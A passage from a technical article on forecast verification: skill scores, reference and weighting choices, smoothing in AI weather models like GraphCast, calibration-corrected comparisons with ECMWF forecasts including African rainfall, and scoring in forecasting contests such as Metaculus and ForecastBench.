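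- Choose an event that is equally common everywhere, such as rain heavier than on 90% of local days. Climatology then has the same expected Brier score at every station.

The last option changes what the score measures. The threshold might be 2 mm in a dry place and 40 mm in a wet one, so an engineer couldn't use the result to judge how well the forecasts predict 25 mm. Hamill and Juras advise evaluators to describe their method fully, whichever they choose, and to check that it gives climatology a score of zero.

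Averaging by climate group also has a drawback, because errors in dry places can have a very large effect. Hamill, Hagedorn and Whitaker (2008), in *Probabilistic Forecast Calibration Using ECMWF and GFS Ensemble Reforecasts. Part II*, used ten climate groups to test 12-hour rainfall forecasts in the United States. For rainfall above 5 mm, the uncorrected forecasts from both ECMWF and the US model were worse than climatology. Both models predicted too much rain during the day, and their skill varied between day and night. Hamill and colleagues attribute the size of these swings partly to the averaging method, since a small change in bias can greatly reduce skill where rain is rare.

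If nine groups of stations each have a skill of 20% and a desert group has −200%, the average is −2%. The desert forecasts may be only slightly wrong in absolute terms, because climatology's error there is small. An evaluator who reports average skill should therefore also report the results for each group, or at least the median.

### When the reference comes from the same sample

Evaluators often calculate climatology from the same observations they use to score the forecasts. Jolliffe and Stephenson explain that the Brier skill score is then no longer proper, because the outcome of each forecast also changes the reference error.

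Suppose an evaluator scores ten forecasts, and the reference error is b(1 − b), where b is the share of the ten days on which it rained. After nine days, it has rained once. If the tenth day is dry, b will be 0.1 and the reference error 0.09. If it rains, b will be 0.2 and the reference error 0.16. The same squared error therefore costs almost twice as much on a dry day. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 50% gets the best expected skill by reporting

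0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.16) = 36%.

Suppose a forecaster has one of 100 forecasts left to make, 10 of the first 99 days were wet, and she believes the chance of rain is 50%. Her best report is 48%. Murphy considered 100 forecasts enough to make the score approximately strictly proper. But a large sample is not enough if the event is rare. If the event has happened only once in the first 999 of 1,000 forecasts, the best report for the same 50% belief is 33%.

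Jolliffe and Stephenson note that the score remains proper if the reference error is a constant that comes from other data. Taking the climatological probability from earlier records is not enough if the evaluator scores it on the test days, because the reference error still depends on what happens on those days.

This matters most in practice when people tune a model to improve its average skill over many short records. Adding stations doesn't help, because each station's error is still divided by a reference error from its own small sample. *Learning with the Nash-Sutcliffe loss* (Tyralis and Papacharalampous, 2026) proves that the forecast with the best expected Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency is a weighted mean of the possible outcomes, in which outcomes with little variation get the most weight.

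For example, suppose a river has two equally likely futures. In the calm one, the flow is 1 today and 3 tomorrow, and in the flood, it is 0 today and 20 tomorrow. The squared differences from each future's average add up to 2 for the calm river and 200 for the flood, so the calm future gets 100 times the weight. The ordinary mean of tomorrow's flow is 11.5, but the forecast for tomorrow with the best expected score is 3.2. A model tuned to maximize this expected score could seriously underestimate floods.

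The problem matters much less for forecasts that already exist, if the forecasters were not trying to improve this score.

### Wheatcroft's case against skill scores

Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, argues that evaluators should usually report the plain difference between two scores instead of a skill score. One of his objections to skill scores is that a skill of 1 is often impossible, because the forecaster would have to know the outcome exactly. Measurements of today's weather always contain errors, which grow as the forecast runs, so even a perfect model could give only probabilities.

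At the wet tropical station described earlier, forecasts based on today's weather had a skill of 2.8% against climatology. If nothing else about tomorrow's rain were predictable, no forecast could be expected to have a higher skill, and 2.8% would look poor only because the scale runs to 100%. Correcting for this requires knowing the best achievable score, which Wheatcroft doesn't expect to be available in practice.

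He also shows that skill scores from small samples are biased. Take two equally good methods whose errors are independent and follow the same bell curve centred on zero. With N forecasts, the expected skill of one method against the other is

1 − N/(N − 2) = −2/(N − 2).

If two methods are equally accurate, the average skill of one relative to the other is −25% for 10 forecasts, −7% for 30 and −2% for 100. It is negative because an unusually small reference error raises the ratio of errors by more than an unusually large one lowers it. Either method can be the reference, so each appears to be 25% worse than the other after 10 forecasts. An average over 500 stations with 10 forecasts each would still be about −25%, and the large number of stations would make this false result look very certain.

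Wheatcroft's last objection is that the skill form can make a score harder to interpret. A skill of 25% has a clear meaning when the mean absolute error falls from 4 to 3 degrees. But a difference of 1 in the base-2 logarithmic score means that one method typically gave twice as much probability to what happened, and a skill score loses that information.

Plain differences avoid the bias and the incentive to hedge, but they don't solve the weighting problem. In the opening example, B's pooled error is 2.3 square degrees smaller than A's, almost entirely because of the mid-latitude station. One solution is to divide each station's error by a constant, such as the average error of persistence forecasts there over the previous 20 years. If evaluators fix these constants in advance, a proper score stays proper, and a reference error that varies with the sample doesn't bias the average. Stations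 with very small constants can still dominate the average, so evaluators may need to group them or set a minimum constant.

### Choosing the weights in advance

An evaluator has to decide whether to average errors or skill, and how much weight to give each station. Suppose a network has two tropical stations and eight mid-latitude ones, with the same errors as in the opening example, but 90% of the people it serves live in the tropics.

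| What counts equally | Weight of the tropics | Error, A | Error, B | Average skill, A | Average skill, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each station | 20% | 12.10 | **8.18** | 42% | **50%** |
| Each climate | 50% | 7.75 | **5.45** | **45%** | 35% |
| Each person | 90% | 1.95 | **1.81** | **49%** | 15% |

B always has the smaller average error here, but A has the higher average skill when each climate or each person counts equally. Weighting by population therefore doesn't determine which forecast is better unless the evaluator has also decided whether to average error or skill.

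Weighting by case gives the same result as weighting by station if every station has the same number of forecasts. If the tropical stations often fail to report, weighting by case gives them less weight. Weighting by difficulty gives more weight to places where the reference has larger errors, as pooled skill does automatically. This suits an agency that wants to reduce the total error, but not one that has promised equal service to every region.

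No error measure, reference forecast or set of station weights is correct for every purpose, but an evaluator who picks them after seeing the results can choose which forecast wins. The evaluator should therefore announce all three before the test begins, and publish the results for each station so that people with other priorities can apply their own weights.

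## AI weather models: how calibration changes the ranking

Developers also use scoring rules to train AI weather models. They adjust a model until its forecasts of decades of past weather get the best average score, so their choice of score determines what kind of forecast the model learns to make. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, a global model, to minimize mean squared error. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the mean, so GraphCast learned to forecast an average of the ways the weather could turn out.

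A physics-based model calculates one possible course of the weather, including any storms, and is not optimized for squared error. Comparing it by squared error with an AI model trained to minimize that error therefore favours the AI model.

### Why smoothing lowers the squared error

Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, explain with a little algebra why such models weaken storms. Suppose the weather varies with a standard deviation of 1, and the forecast has a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of ρ with the weather. The expected squared error is

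1 + σ² − 2σρ,

which is lowest when σ = ρ. If ρ is 0.6, a forecast that varies as much as the real weather has an error of 0.80, while one with only 60% of the variation has an error of 0.64.

This is the same damping that improved temperature forecasts, but here it applies separately to weather features of each size. A model can predict a pressure pattern thousands of kilometres across quite well days ahead, so it keeps the pattern at nearly full strength. It flattens small features because it predicts them much less well.

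Subich and colleagues found that GraphCast's five-day forecasts for 2022 had lost a quarter of the natural variation (measured as energy) at wavelengths of about 1,250 km, and more at shorter ones, even though the model's grid points are less than 30 km apart. They also found that, during training, a coarser version of the model first learned to smooth away features with a wavelength of about 400 km, then partly restored them as its predictions improved.

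### The double penalty

A grid of nine cells shows why a squared-error score favours smooth forecasts. A storm drops 9 mm of rain on the middle cell and none on the others. One forecast predicts 9 mm in the wrong cell, another predicts no rain, and a third predicts 1 mm in every cell.

| | Observed | Sharp forecast | No storm | Smooth forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row (mm) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
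| Middle row (mm) | 0, 9, 0 | 0, 0, 9 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Bottom row (mm) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Mean squared error (mm²) | – | 18 | 9 | **8** |
| Mean absolute error (mm) | – | 2.0 | **1.0** | 1.8 |

The sharp forecast is wrong by 9 mm in two cells, so it gets the double penalty for a miss and a false alarm. "No storm" has half the error, and the smooth forecast does slightly better. Even a forecaster who put the storm in the right cell half of the time would have an average error of 9, worse than the smooth forecast. Training on absolute error would not solve the problem, because "no storm" would then have the best score.

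The penalty depends on the size of the feature. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) treats a weather feature as a wave of amplitude A. If the forecast puts the wave in the wrong place, the mean squared error is

A²(1 − cos φ),

where φ is the displacement as an angle, with 360° for a full wavelength. Leaving the wave out gives an error of A²/2, so including it makes the score worse once it is more than 60°, or a sixth of a wavelength, out of place. For a wavelength of 200 km, typical of thunderstorm systems, that is only 33 km. For a planetary wave 8,000 km long, it is over 1,300 km. The paper puts the penalty for a 50 km shift at 1,600 times as much for the thunderstorm system as for the planetary wave. That figure comes from an approximation for small shifts, and the full formula gives about 1,300.

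### Keeping storms at full strength

Subich and colleagues fixed much of the smoothing by changing the training score. The squared error above can also be written as

(1 − σ)² + 2σ(1 − ρ).

The first part of the error penalizes the wrong strength, and the second penalizes a poor match with the weather. A model can reduce the second part just by lowering σ, so the modified error replaces the σ in that part with 1, or with σ² if that is larger. When ρ is 0.6, the full-strength forecast's error stays at 0.80, but the weakened forecast's error rises from 0.64 to 0.96.

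They applied this change at each wavelength and briefly retrained GraphCast, which took about 26 days of computing on one graphics processor, compared with about a year to train similar models from scratch. The finest scale that the five-day forecasts could represent realistically shrank from about 1,250 km to 160 km. Both versions put Hurricane Ian within about 125 km of its true position five days ahead, but the original made it unrealistically weak. Over the summer of 2022, the new version predicted stronger and more realistic tropical cyclones and placed them no less accurately.

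Another solution is to train an ensemble on the CRPS. In the nine-cell example, a forecast that gives every cell a 1-in-9 chance of 9 mm has a CRPS of 0.89 mm. This is better than any of the three single forecasts, whose CRPS equals their absolute error. An ensemble can represent this forecast by keeping the storm at full strength and varying its location between model runs.

Google DeepMind trained its FGN model on the CRPS. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) reports that FGN had a better CRPS than GenCast, the company's earlier ensemble model, for 99.9% of the combinations of weather variable, height and lead time, with an average improvement of 6.5%. *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched-Grid* (2025) applies the same approach to forecasts with kilometre-scale detail, where smoothing is a bigger problem.

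### Record heat, cold and wind

Smoothing should hurt forecasts most when the weather is extreme. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared GraphCast and two other AI models with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast. Over all days in 2020, most of the AI models had smaller errors than HRES. A second comparison covered only cases in which the temperature or wind in a grid cell broke the 1979–2017 record for that month. HRES was more accurate for all three types of record (162,751 heat, 32,991 cold and 53,345 wind) at nearly all lead times.

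The AI models predicted too few records, and their errors were larger when the weather broke the old record by a wider margin. In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), one of the researchers said that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

But scoring only the days on which a record fell ignores false alarms. A model could do well on such days by predicting extremes all the time. Zhang and colleagues also scored the cases in which the forecast itself exceeded the record, and HRES still did better. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, went further and applied several scores to the same forecasts for 2022. One was a threshold-weighted squared error, which counts only the part of the error that concerns values beyond the record. Suppose the old record is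 40 °C:

| Penalty | Forecast 39 °C, observed 41 °C | Forecast 41 °C, observed 39 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 4 | 4 |
| Squared error on record days only | 4 | Not counted |
| Threshold-weighted squared error | 1 | 3 |

On record days only, HRES generally had the best score. By the threshold-weighted score, it was the worst of the four models at longer lead times, and an AI model called Aurora was generally the best. Their records for heat explain why:

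| | HRES | GraphCast | Aurora | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed records that the model missed | **47%** | 70% | 73% | 82% |
| Record forecasts that were false alarms | 65% | 50% | **29%** | 50% |
| Record forecasts per observed record | 1.52 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.37 |

HRES predicted too many heat records and the AI models too few. Biegert and colleagues found that the four models' forecasts contained roughly the same amount of information about extremes, though Pangu-Weather's contained the least. The large differences in score came mainly from miscalibration. Based on these figures, a city that would much rather open cooling centres unnecessarily than miss a heatwave could reasonably choose HRES, even though the threshold-weighted score ranks it last.

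In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should compare ensembles instead, because HRES and GraphCast are designed for different purposes. They tested forecasts of heat over land in 2022. In 39–45% of record-breaking cases, depending on lead time, the observed temperature was higher than in any run of ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9–17% for FGN and 11–21% for GenCast. Three days ahead, FGN's Brier score for records was 24% better than the ECMWF ensemble's, and GenCast's was 21% better.

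The ranking also depended on which data served as the truth. ECMWF's operational analysis contained 795,818 record cases for the year and its ERA5 reconstruction of past weather contained 622,799, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The figures above use the operational analysis, on which the developers had fine-tuned both AI models. Against ERA5, ECMWF's ensemble had the better Brier score for records at some lead times. Against readings from 5,778 weather stations, the AI models again scored better, but by smaller margins of 10% for FGN and 7% for GenCast three days ahead.

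### Correcting every model the same way

Single forecasts are still common, and statistical correction offers a way to compare them with each other and with ensembles. Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, propose the following procedure:

1. Collect a model's forecasts and the matching observations.
2. Replace each forecast with a probability distribution based on what happened after similar forecasts. The only constraint is that a higher forecast must never lead to a lower distribution. Among all the distributions that meet it, choose those with the best average CRPS.
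3. Use that average CRPS to compare the models.

Statisticians call the second step isotonic distributional regression, or IDR. The example below applies it to two invented models over four days.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rain (mm) | 0 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Model A (mm) | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Model B (mm) | 6 | 6 | 14 | 14 |

Model B predicts far too much rain, but both models give a lower forecast for the two drier days and a higher one for the two wetter days. In both models, 0 and 4 mm were equally common after the lower forecast, and 4 and 12 mm were equally common after the higher one. The correction therefore turns both models' forecasts into the same probability forecasts.

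| CRPS (mm) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| After correction | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Climatology from the four days | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Miscalibration (before minus after) | 1.50 | 3.50 |
| Discrimination (climatology minus after) | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The original score equals climatology's score plus miscalibration minus discrimination. For model A, that is 2.25 + 1.50 − 0.75 = 3.00. Miscalibration is the part of the error that the correction removes. Discrimination measures how well the forecasts distinguish one day from another, and changing their scale cannot increase it.

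Gneiting and colleagues tested how correcting calibration changes the ranking, using four simulated forecasters with identical information. Before correction, the best forecaster depended on the error measure, but afterwards all four had a continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) of 3.52.

After correction, GraphCast beat HRES in real forecasts of surface pressure, temperature and wind for 2020 at every lead time from one to ten days, when both models started from the same initial data. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to extremes. With correction, GraphCast beat HRES for every type of monthly record at every lead time. Zhang and colleagues had found the opposite for the same year using uncorrected forecasts. GraphCast's advantage was less consistent in the 2022 tests, where HRES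 did best at short lead times even after correction.

### Nath's comparison of rainfall forecasts for Africa

*Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (Shruti Nath and colleagues, September 2026) used this kind of correction to test AI models on African rainfall. It compared ECMWF's 50-member ensemble with GraphCast, which issues a single forecast, and with the GenCast and FGN ensembles. Earlier studies had shown how much physics-based rainfall forecasts for the region can improve with correction.

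Africa has few rain gauges, so Nath and colleagues repeated every test with three sets of observations that combine satellite and gauge data. IMERG comes from NASA and the Japanese space agency, RFEv2 from a US famine-warning programme, and CHIRPS from researchers in California who designed it mainly to monitor drought.

Each combination of model, lead time, dataset and climate zone had its own correction, with all the grid points in a zone pooled to provide enough data. The forecasts covered 2020–2025, with some years missing for some models. The corrections were tested on two years at a time, after being fitted to the remaining years. For the three ensembles, the correction used only the average of the runs, which worked better than using all the runs and took less computing.

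The table compares the corrected forecasts. An area counts as wet in months that average at least 1 mm of rain a day.

| Observations | All areas | Wet areas | Dry areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMERG | AI models better | AI models better by about 0.17 mm a day | Little difference |
| RFEv2 | No significant difference | AI models better by about 0.08 mm a day | Little difference |
| CHIRPS | Only GraphCast beat climatology | AI models better by about 0.08 mm a day | All worse than climatology, GraphCast the least |

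The AI models' lead in wet areas therefore appeared in all three datasets. It shrank with altitude, and above 2,000 m there was no meaningful difference in the IMERG or RFEv2 results. In dry areas above 2,000 m, ECMWF's ensemble did better in the RFEv2 and CHIRPS results. Nath and colleagues attribute this advantage to the ensemble's finer grid, which represents mountains better. The grid is still too coarse to represent individual thunderstorms, which may be why it gives no similar advantage in wet areas.

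GraphCast's good score against CHIRPS in dry areas may not reflect better forecasting. CHIRPS always reports zero rain where the long-term average is zero, which favours a model that predicts no rain outright. But weather models also tend to predict too much light rain, so GraphCast's advantage could be real. Only gauge readings could show which explanation is right.

Across Africa, FGN and GraphCast both beat ECMWF's ensemble by a median of about 5%. The gains were 3–5% in the Congo Basin at all lead times, and 7–10% in eastern and southern Africa outside June–September. Around Cameroon and Gabon in June–September, they were over 15% one day ahead but 2–5% at longer lead times. June–September was the hardest season to forecast everywhere. ECMWF's ensemble beat climatology up to 5–7 days ahead, and the AI models usually did so up to 7–9 days ahead.

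The median of 5% includes only grid cells where the difference was statistically significant. For FGN, these were more than half of the cells in most cases with IMERG, but a quarter or fewer with CHIRPS. Small gains are rarely statistically significant, so the advantage in a typical cell is probably below 5%.

### GraphCast against FGN

Surprisingly, GraphCast's single forecast did as well as FGN's ensemble, perhaps partly because of how Nath and colleagues compared them. GraphCast's training makes its forecast an estimate of the mean, and they used only the mean of FGN's runs. They were therefore comparing two estimates of the same quantity, without FGN's information about which days were more uncertain. Even so, FGN had significant gains over more of the continent at longer lead times. Averaging many runs cancels some of the errors that build up in a single one.

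Before correction, GraphCast is at a large disadvantage under the CRPS. If forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 mm, a well-calibrated ensemble has an expected CRPS of 0.56 mm. A single forecast of the mean scores 0.80 mm, which is 41% worse, although it is as accurate as the ensemble's mean. Rainfall doesn't follow a bell curve, so the disadvantage in Africa will differ. The study's supplement plots the uncorrected scores as curves but doesn't list their values.

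For temperature forecasts three days ahead, Wessel and colleagues report that FGN's CRPS was 25% better than that of ECMWF's uncorrected ensemble, and GenCast's was 17% better. Correcting ECMWF's ensemble improved its CRPS by 14%, which reduces FGN's lead to about 13% and GenCast's to about 3%. Wessel and colleagues did not correct the AI models, which might also have improved.

### Overlapping data and changing models

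Nath and colleagues point out that developers had fine-tuned the AI models on weather data from 2016–2022, which overlaps with the first three years of the test. This could make the models look better than they would be in real use. The comparison that gave the 5% median largely avoids the problem by using only 2024 and 2025, but that leaves just two years of evidence.

The physics-based model also changed during the test. In June 2023, ECMWF halved the grid spacing of its ensemble from about 18 to 9 km. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) reports that another upgrade in November 2024 improved the CRPS of one-day winter temperature forecasts in the northern hemisphere by 11%, with more mixed effects in the tropics. Because an upgrade can change a score by more than the 5% that separated the models in Africa, that result applies to the particular versions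 tested. Upgrades can also make an AI model worse, because its starting data come from the physics-based system and may no longer resemble its training data.

Google's charity, Google.org, funded the study, and Google DeepMind developed all three AI models. According to the paper, the funder had no role in the design or analysis, but the acknowledgements list a co-author of the FGN paper among those who gave feedback on the design. One of the study's authors works at ECMWF.

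### Before or after correction?

A national weather service choosing a model to build on should care most about the corrected score, because it will normally adjust the output to local observations before publishing, and an error it can easily remove is a poor reason to reject a model. Evidence also suggests that corrected scores are realistic. Gneiting and colleagues found that the corrected score of HRES closely matched the actual CRPS of ECMWF's ensemble, though the corrected score was slightly better than the ensemble's one day ahead and worse at seven to ten days.

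Calibration does not help someone who uses the raw forecast. GraphCast missed 70% of heat records in 2022, and a person who reads its temperature forecast on a website will not know how to adjust it. Calibration also requires an archive of past forecasts and reliable observations, which a small weather service may lack, especially for a new model version.

IDR-corrected forecasts can give probability only to values that occurred in the data used to fit the correction, so a service that fitted it to past years would give no chance to an unprecedented amount of rain. Tests of extremes avoid this problem when they fit the correction to the same year they score, because any new record is already in the data. When Biegert and colleagues fitted the correction to 2018–2019 and applied it to 2020, the ranking of HRES and Pangu-Weather largely held at the 99th percentile, but the loss from using earlier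 data generally grew at more extreme thresholds.

The correction also treats each place separately. Suppose ten towns along a river each have a 50% chance of heavy rain. The flood risk is much greater if one storm would hit all ten than if each town's rain were independent, but the corrected forecasts are the same in both cases. Nath and colleagues therefore limit their claim that GraphCast is nearly as good as FGN to forecasts for single points. A flood forecaster may still need FGN's individual runs, which show which places could get rain at the same time.

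Evaluators can publish scores for both raw and corrected forecasts. *How Metrics Are Computed*, the guide to a public scorecard of weather models, describes temperature errors calculated before and after subtracting each model's average error at each station. Splitting the score into miscalibration and discrimination is even more informative, because it shows how much of a model's error a weather service could hope to remove.

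## Forecasting contests outside meteorology

People and AI systems also compete to predict elections, wars, interest rates and share prices. A weather service has to forecast for every station every day, but contestants can usually choose which questions to answer, so their average Brier scores depend on which questions they choose as well as on how well they forecast.

Suppose Ana answers questions that are nearly settled, and Ben answers ones that could go either way.

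| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Own Brier score | **0.05** | 0.18 |
| Crowd's Brier score on the same questions | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Own score minus the crowd's | +0.01 | **−0.04** |

Ana's Brier score is much better than Ben's, but she did worse than the crowd on her questions, while Ben did better than the crowd on his. Ben may have been unable to match her score on his questions, because even someone who knows that an event has exactly a 60% chance has an expected Brier score of 0.24.

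### Scores against chance and against other people

The forecasting website Metaculus publishes two scores, both based on p, the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives these formulas for a yes-or-no question:

baseline score = 100 × (log₂ p + 1)

peer score = 100 × (ln p − the average of ln p for the other forecasters)

The baseline score compares a forecast with a constant 50%. Someone who forecasts 80% gets +68 if the event happens and −132 if it doesn't. The peer score compares the forecast with everyone else's on the same question. Here is one question each for Ana and Ben:

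| | Own p | Others' p | Baseline score | Peer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, nearly settled question | 96% | 97% | **+94** | −1 |
| Ben, open question | 60% | 40% | +26 | **+41** |

The two scores disagree here because Ana and Ben answered different questions. If the same N people answer every yes-or-no question at the same times, each person's peer score is 100 × N/(N − 1) times the difference between their log score and the group's average. That average is the same for everyone, so both scores rank people in the same order.

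Metaculus keeps a leaderboard for each type of score it uses. It wanted the baseline score to be one "that users can reliably increase with time, effort and skill". The baseline leaderboard adds up scores over many questions, which rewards people who answer a lot of them.

Both scores are averages over the whole time a question is open, with 0 for any time before a person's first forecast. Under the current tournament rules in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a person's rank depends on the sum of their peer scores. Questions closely related to others can count for less, and unanswered questions count as 0.

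Good Judgment Open, another public site, uses a relative Brier score, in which negative scores are good. *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts* (Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann, 2020) describes the calculation. On each day that a forecaster has a forecast in place, the site subtracts that day's median Brier score from the forecaster's. It then adds up the differences and divides by the number of days the question was open.

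In their example, four people forecast a question that is open for two days and ends in "yes". The Brier scores are on Brier's original scale, so they are twice what today's scale would give. The last column is based on their proposed replacement score.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Brier score | Relative score | Proposed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 75% | 75% | 0.125 | −0.50 | 0.13 |
| Person 2 | – | 75% | 0.125 | −0.25 | 0.90 |
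| Person 3 | 25% | 25% | 1.125 | +0.50 | 1.13 |
| Person 4 | – | 25% | 1.125 | +0.25 | 1.49 |

Schuler and colleagues think the relative score is wrong to rank person 4 above person 3, because person 3 was already forecasting on day 1, when there was less information. But anyone relying on person 3 was misled for two days instead of one, which supports the existing order.

The proposed score gives later errors more weight and treats a day without a forecast as the worst possible error, so it penalizes silence heavily. Person 2, who gave no forecast for a day and was then right, gets 0.90, while someone who said 50% on both days would get 0.50.

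### Adjusting for difficulty

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. It originally used plain Brier scores. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that these stopped working as a comparison once entrants had answered different questions. The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, and GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, answered none of the same questions.

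ForecastBench now uses a formula that *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) also sets out:

adjusted Brier score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

If the crowd's score measures difficulty and the average difficulty is 0.13, Ana's adjusted score is 0.05 − 0.04 + 0.13 = 0.14 and Ben's is 0.18 − 0.22 + 0.13 = 0.09, so Ben now ranks first.

Half of the questions in each round come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The main leaderboard uses the Brier score of the market price as the measure of each of these questions' difficulty. The other half come from data series, such as share prices and inflation rates. For these, a statistical model uses all the scores together to estimate each question's difficulty and each forecaster's ability.

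The statistical model can compare forecasters who never answered the same question. Suppose an older AI model scored 0.10 on questions where the superforecasters scored 0.08. A year later, it scored 0.14 on questions where a new AI model scored 0.11. The new AI model beat the old one by 0.03, and the superforecasters beat the old one by 0.02, so the new AI model is estimated to be 0.01 ahead of the superforecasters. But if the old AI model had become worse by 0.02 in the meantime because its knowledge was out of date, the superforecasters would be 0.01 ahead. ForecastBench therefore stops using an AI model's scores to estimate question difficulty when the AI model is more than a year past the end of its training data.

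Researchers measure difficulty in other ways. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) subtracts the average Brier score of all the systems that answered a question. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) uses the median forecast of the previous 11 people, which is fairer to early forecasters because later ones know more. According to *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023), the methods range from simple standardization to item response theory, a family of models that estimate a question's difficulty and a person's ability together.

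The adjustment seems to make the Brier score better at ranking forecasters by ability. In simulations by ForecastBench's developers, the rank correlation between scores and true ability was 0.91 for the adjusted Brier score, 0.81 for the peer score and 0.64 for the plain Brier score. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of over 400,000 forecasts on the site, reports these figures.

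Subtracting the full difficulty may overcorrect, however. Dominus found that when the market's Brier score was 1 point higher, the average forecaster's was only about 0.67 points higher. If the same ratio applied to Ana and Ben, one would expect an average forecaster to score 0.12 worse on Ben's questions than on Ana's. Ben scored 0.13 worse than Ana, so Ana would be slightly ahead after all. Dominus found that this made almost no difference to the superforecasters' results.

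Since March 2026, ForecastBench has shown results on a more readable scale, the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √adjusted Brier score). A forecaster who always says 50% scores 50, and a perfect forecaster scores 100. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* first called this index strictly proper, but Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds corrected the claim after readers objected. With one question, the index is equivalent to the absolute error, which rewards a forecast of 0% or 100%. In their example with ten independent questions, the forecast with the best expected score is already very close to the honest one.

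Taking the square root of an average doesn't change how systems rank, but averaging the index over the two types of question can, as *Agentic Forecasting* notes. Suppose one system has Brier scores of 0.04 and 0.16 on the two types, and another has 0.095 on both. The second has the better average Brier score (0.095 against 0.10) but the worse average index (69.2 against 70).

### Who is ahead, people or AI?

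In April 2026, a Google DeepMind model ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard, while the superforecasters ranked first on the main one. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the preliminary leaderboard scores only the data questions. On market questions, the superforecasters had an index of 80.3 and the nearest AI system 75.8. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the two leaderboards did rank forecasters differently. They also had different entrants, because new models wait 50 days before joining the main leaderboard.

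By July, an AI system from the company Cassi ranked above the superforecasters on market questions too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that the human forecasts were a snapshot from 2024. The institute had listed this as a caveat and announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

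Metaculus's results differ from ForecastBench's. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that Metaculus's team of professional forecasters beat a team of the best AI systems in all four quarterly comparisons, by 20 peer points per question in the second quarter of 2025. In May 2026, the professionals were still ahead of every individual system. Some of the difference may come from the questions, since Metaculus staff write theirs by hand and include numerical and multiple-choice ones, while ForecastBench's are all yes-or-no.

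A rank also depends on who else is in the contest. In the Metaculus Cup of summer 2025, one AI system came 37th of 551 entrants, and also 37th of the 51 who had answered more than three quarters of the questions. Because ranks depend on total scores, many of the entrants below it may have ranked lower only because they answered fewer questions.

The index for the same forecasts can also change over time. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August. Their Brier score was still 0.0173 better than the market's, but the average difficulty of the site's questions had risen from about 0.056 to 0.077, which lowered the index from 100 × (1 − √0.039) to 100 × (1 − √0.060).

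The market price serves as the reference forecast here, and entrants could see a recent version of it. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5, the best AI model on market questions at the time, had mostly copied it, with a correlation of 0.994 between its forecasts and the prices. Dominus calculated that submitting the displayed price unchanged would give an index of 70.9 on market questions, and that 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better. An entrant with an index of 68 on these questions therefore did worse than if they had copied the price. In a wider test of 527 entrants, 442 did significantly worse than the displayed price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

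### Ways to win without better forecasts

*Scoring Rules* points out that an average Brier score encourages people to answer only questions that will improve their average. Suppose Ana thinks an event has a 70% chance and the crowd says 50%. Her expected Brier score of 0.21 would worsen her average of 0.05, so she doesn't answer, although her forecast would be useful. If she were scored relative to the crowd, she would answer, because she expects the crowd to get 0.25. But she would gain nothing by answering questions on which she agrees with the crowd.

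ForecastBench limits selective answering by requiring models to answer at least 95% of the questions and treating missing forecasts as 50%. Metaculus gives unanswered questions a score of 0, so people gain by answering any question on which they expect a positive score.

Timing offers another trick. In an example from Metaculus, Alex has a 20% chance of being fired after a review this week. If Alex survives, there is a 5% chance of being fired at the end of the year. The honest forecast is 24% this week and 5% afterwards. If the site averaged scores only up to the day the answer became known, Alex would do better to say 99% this week:

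| Expected baseline score | Honest forecast | 99% in the first week |
|---|---|---|
| Average up to the day of the answer | +36 | **+68** |
| Average over the whole year | **+56** | +48 |

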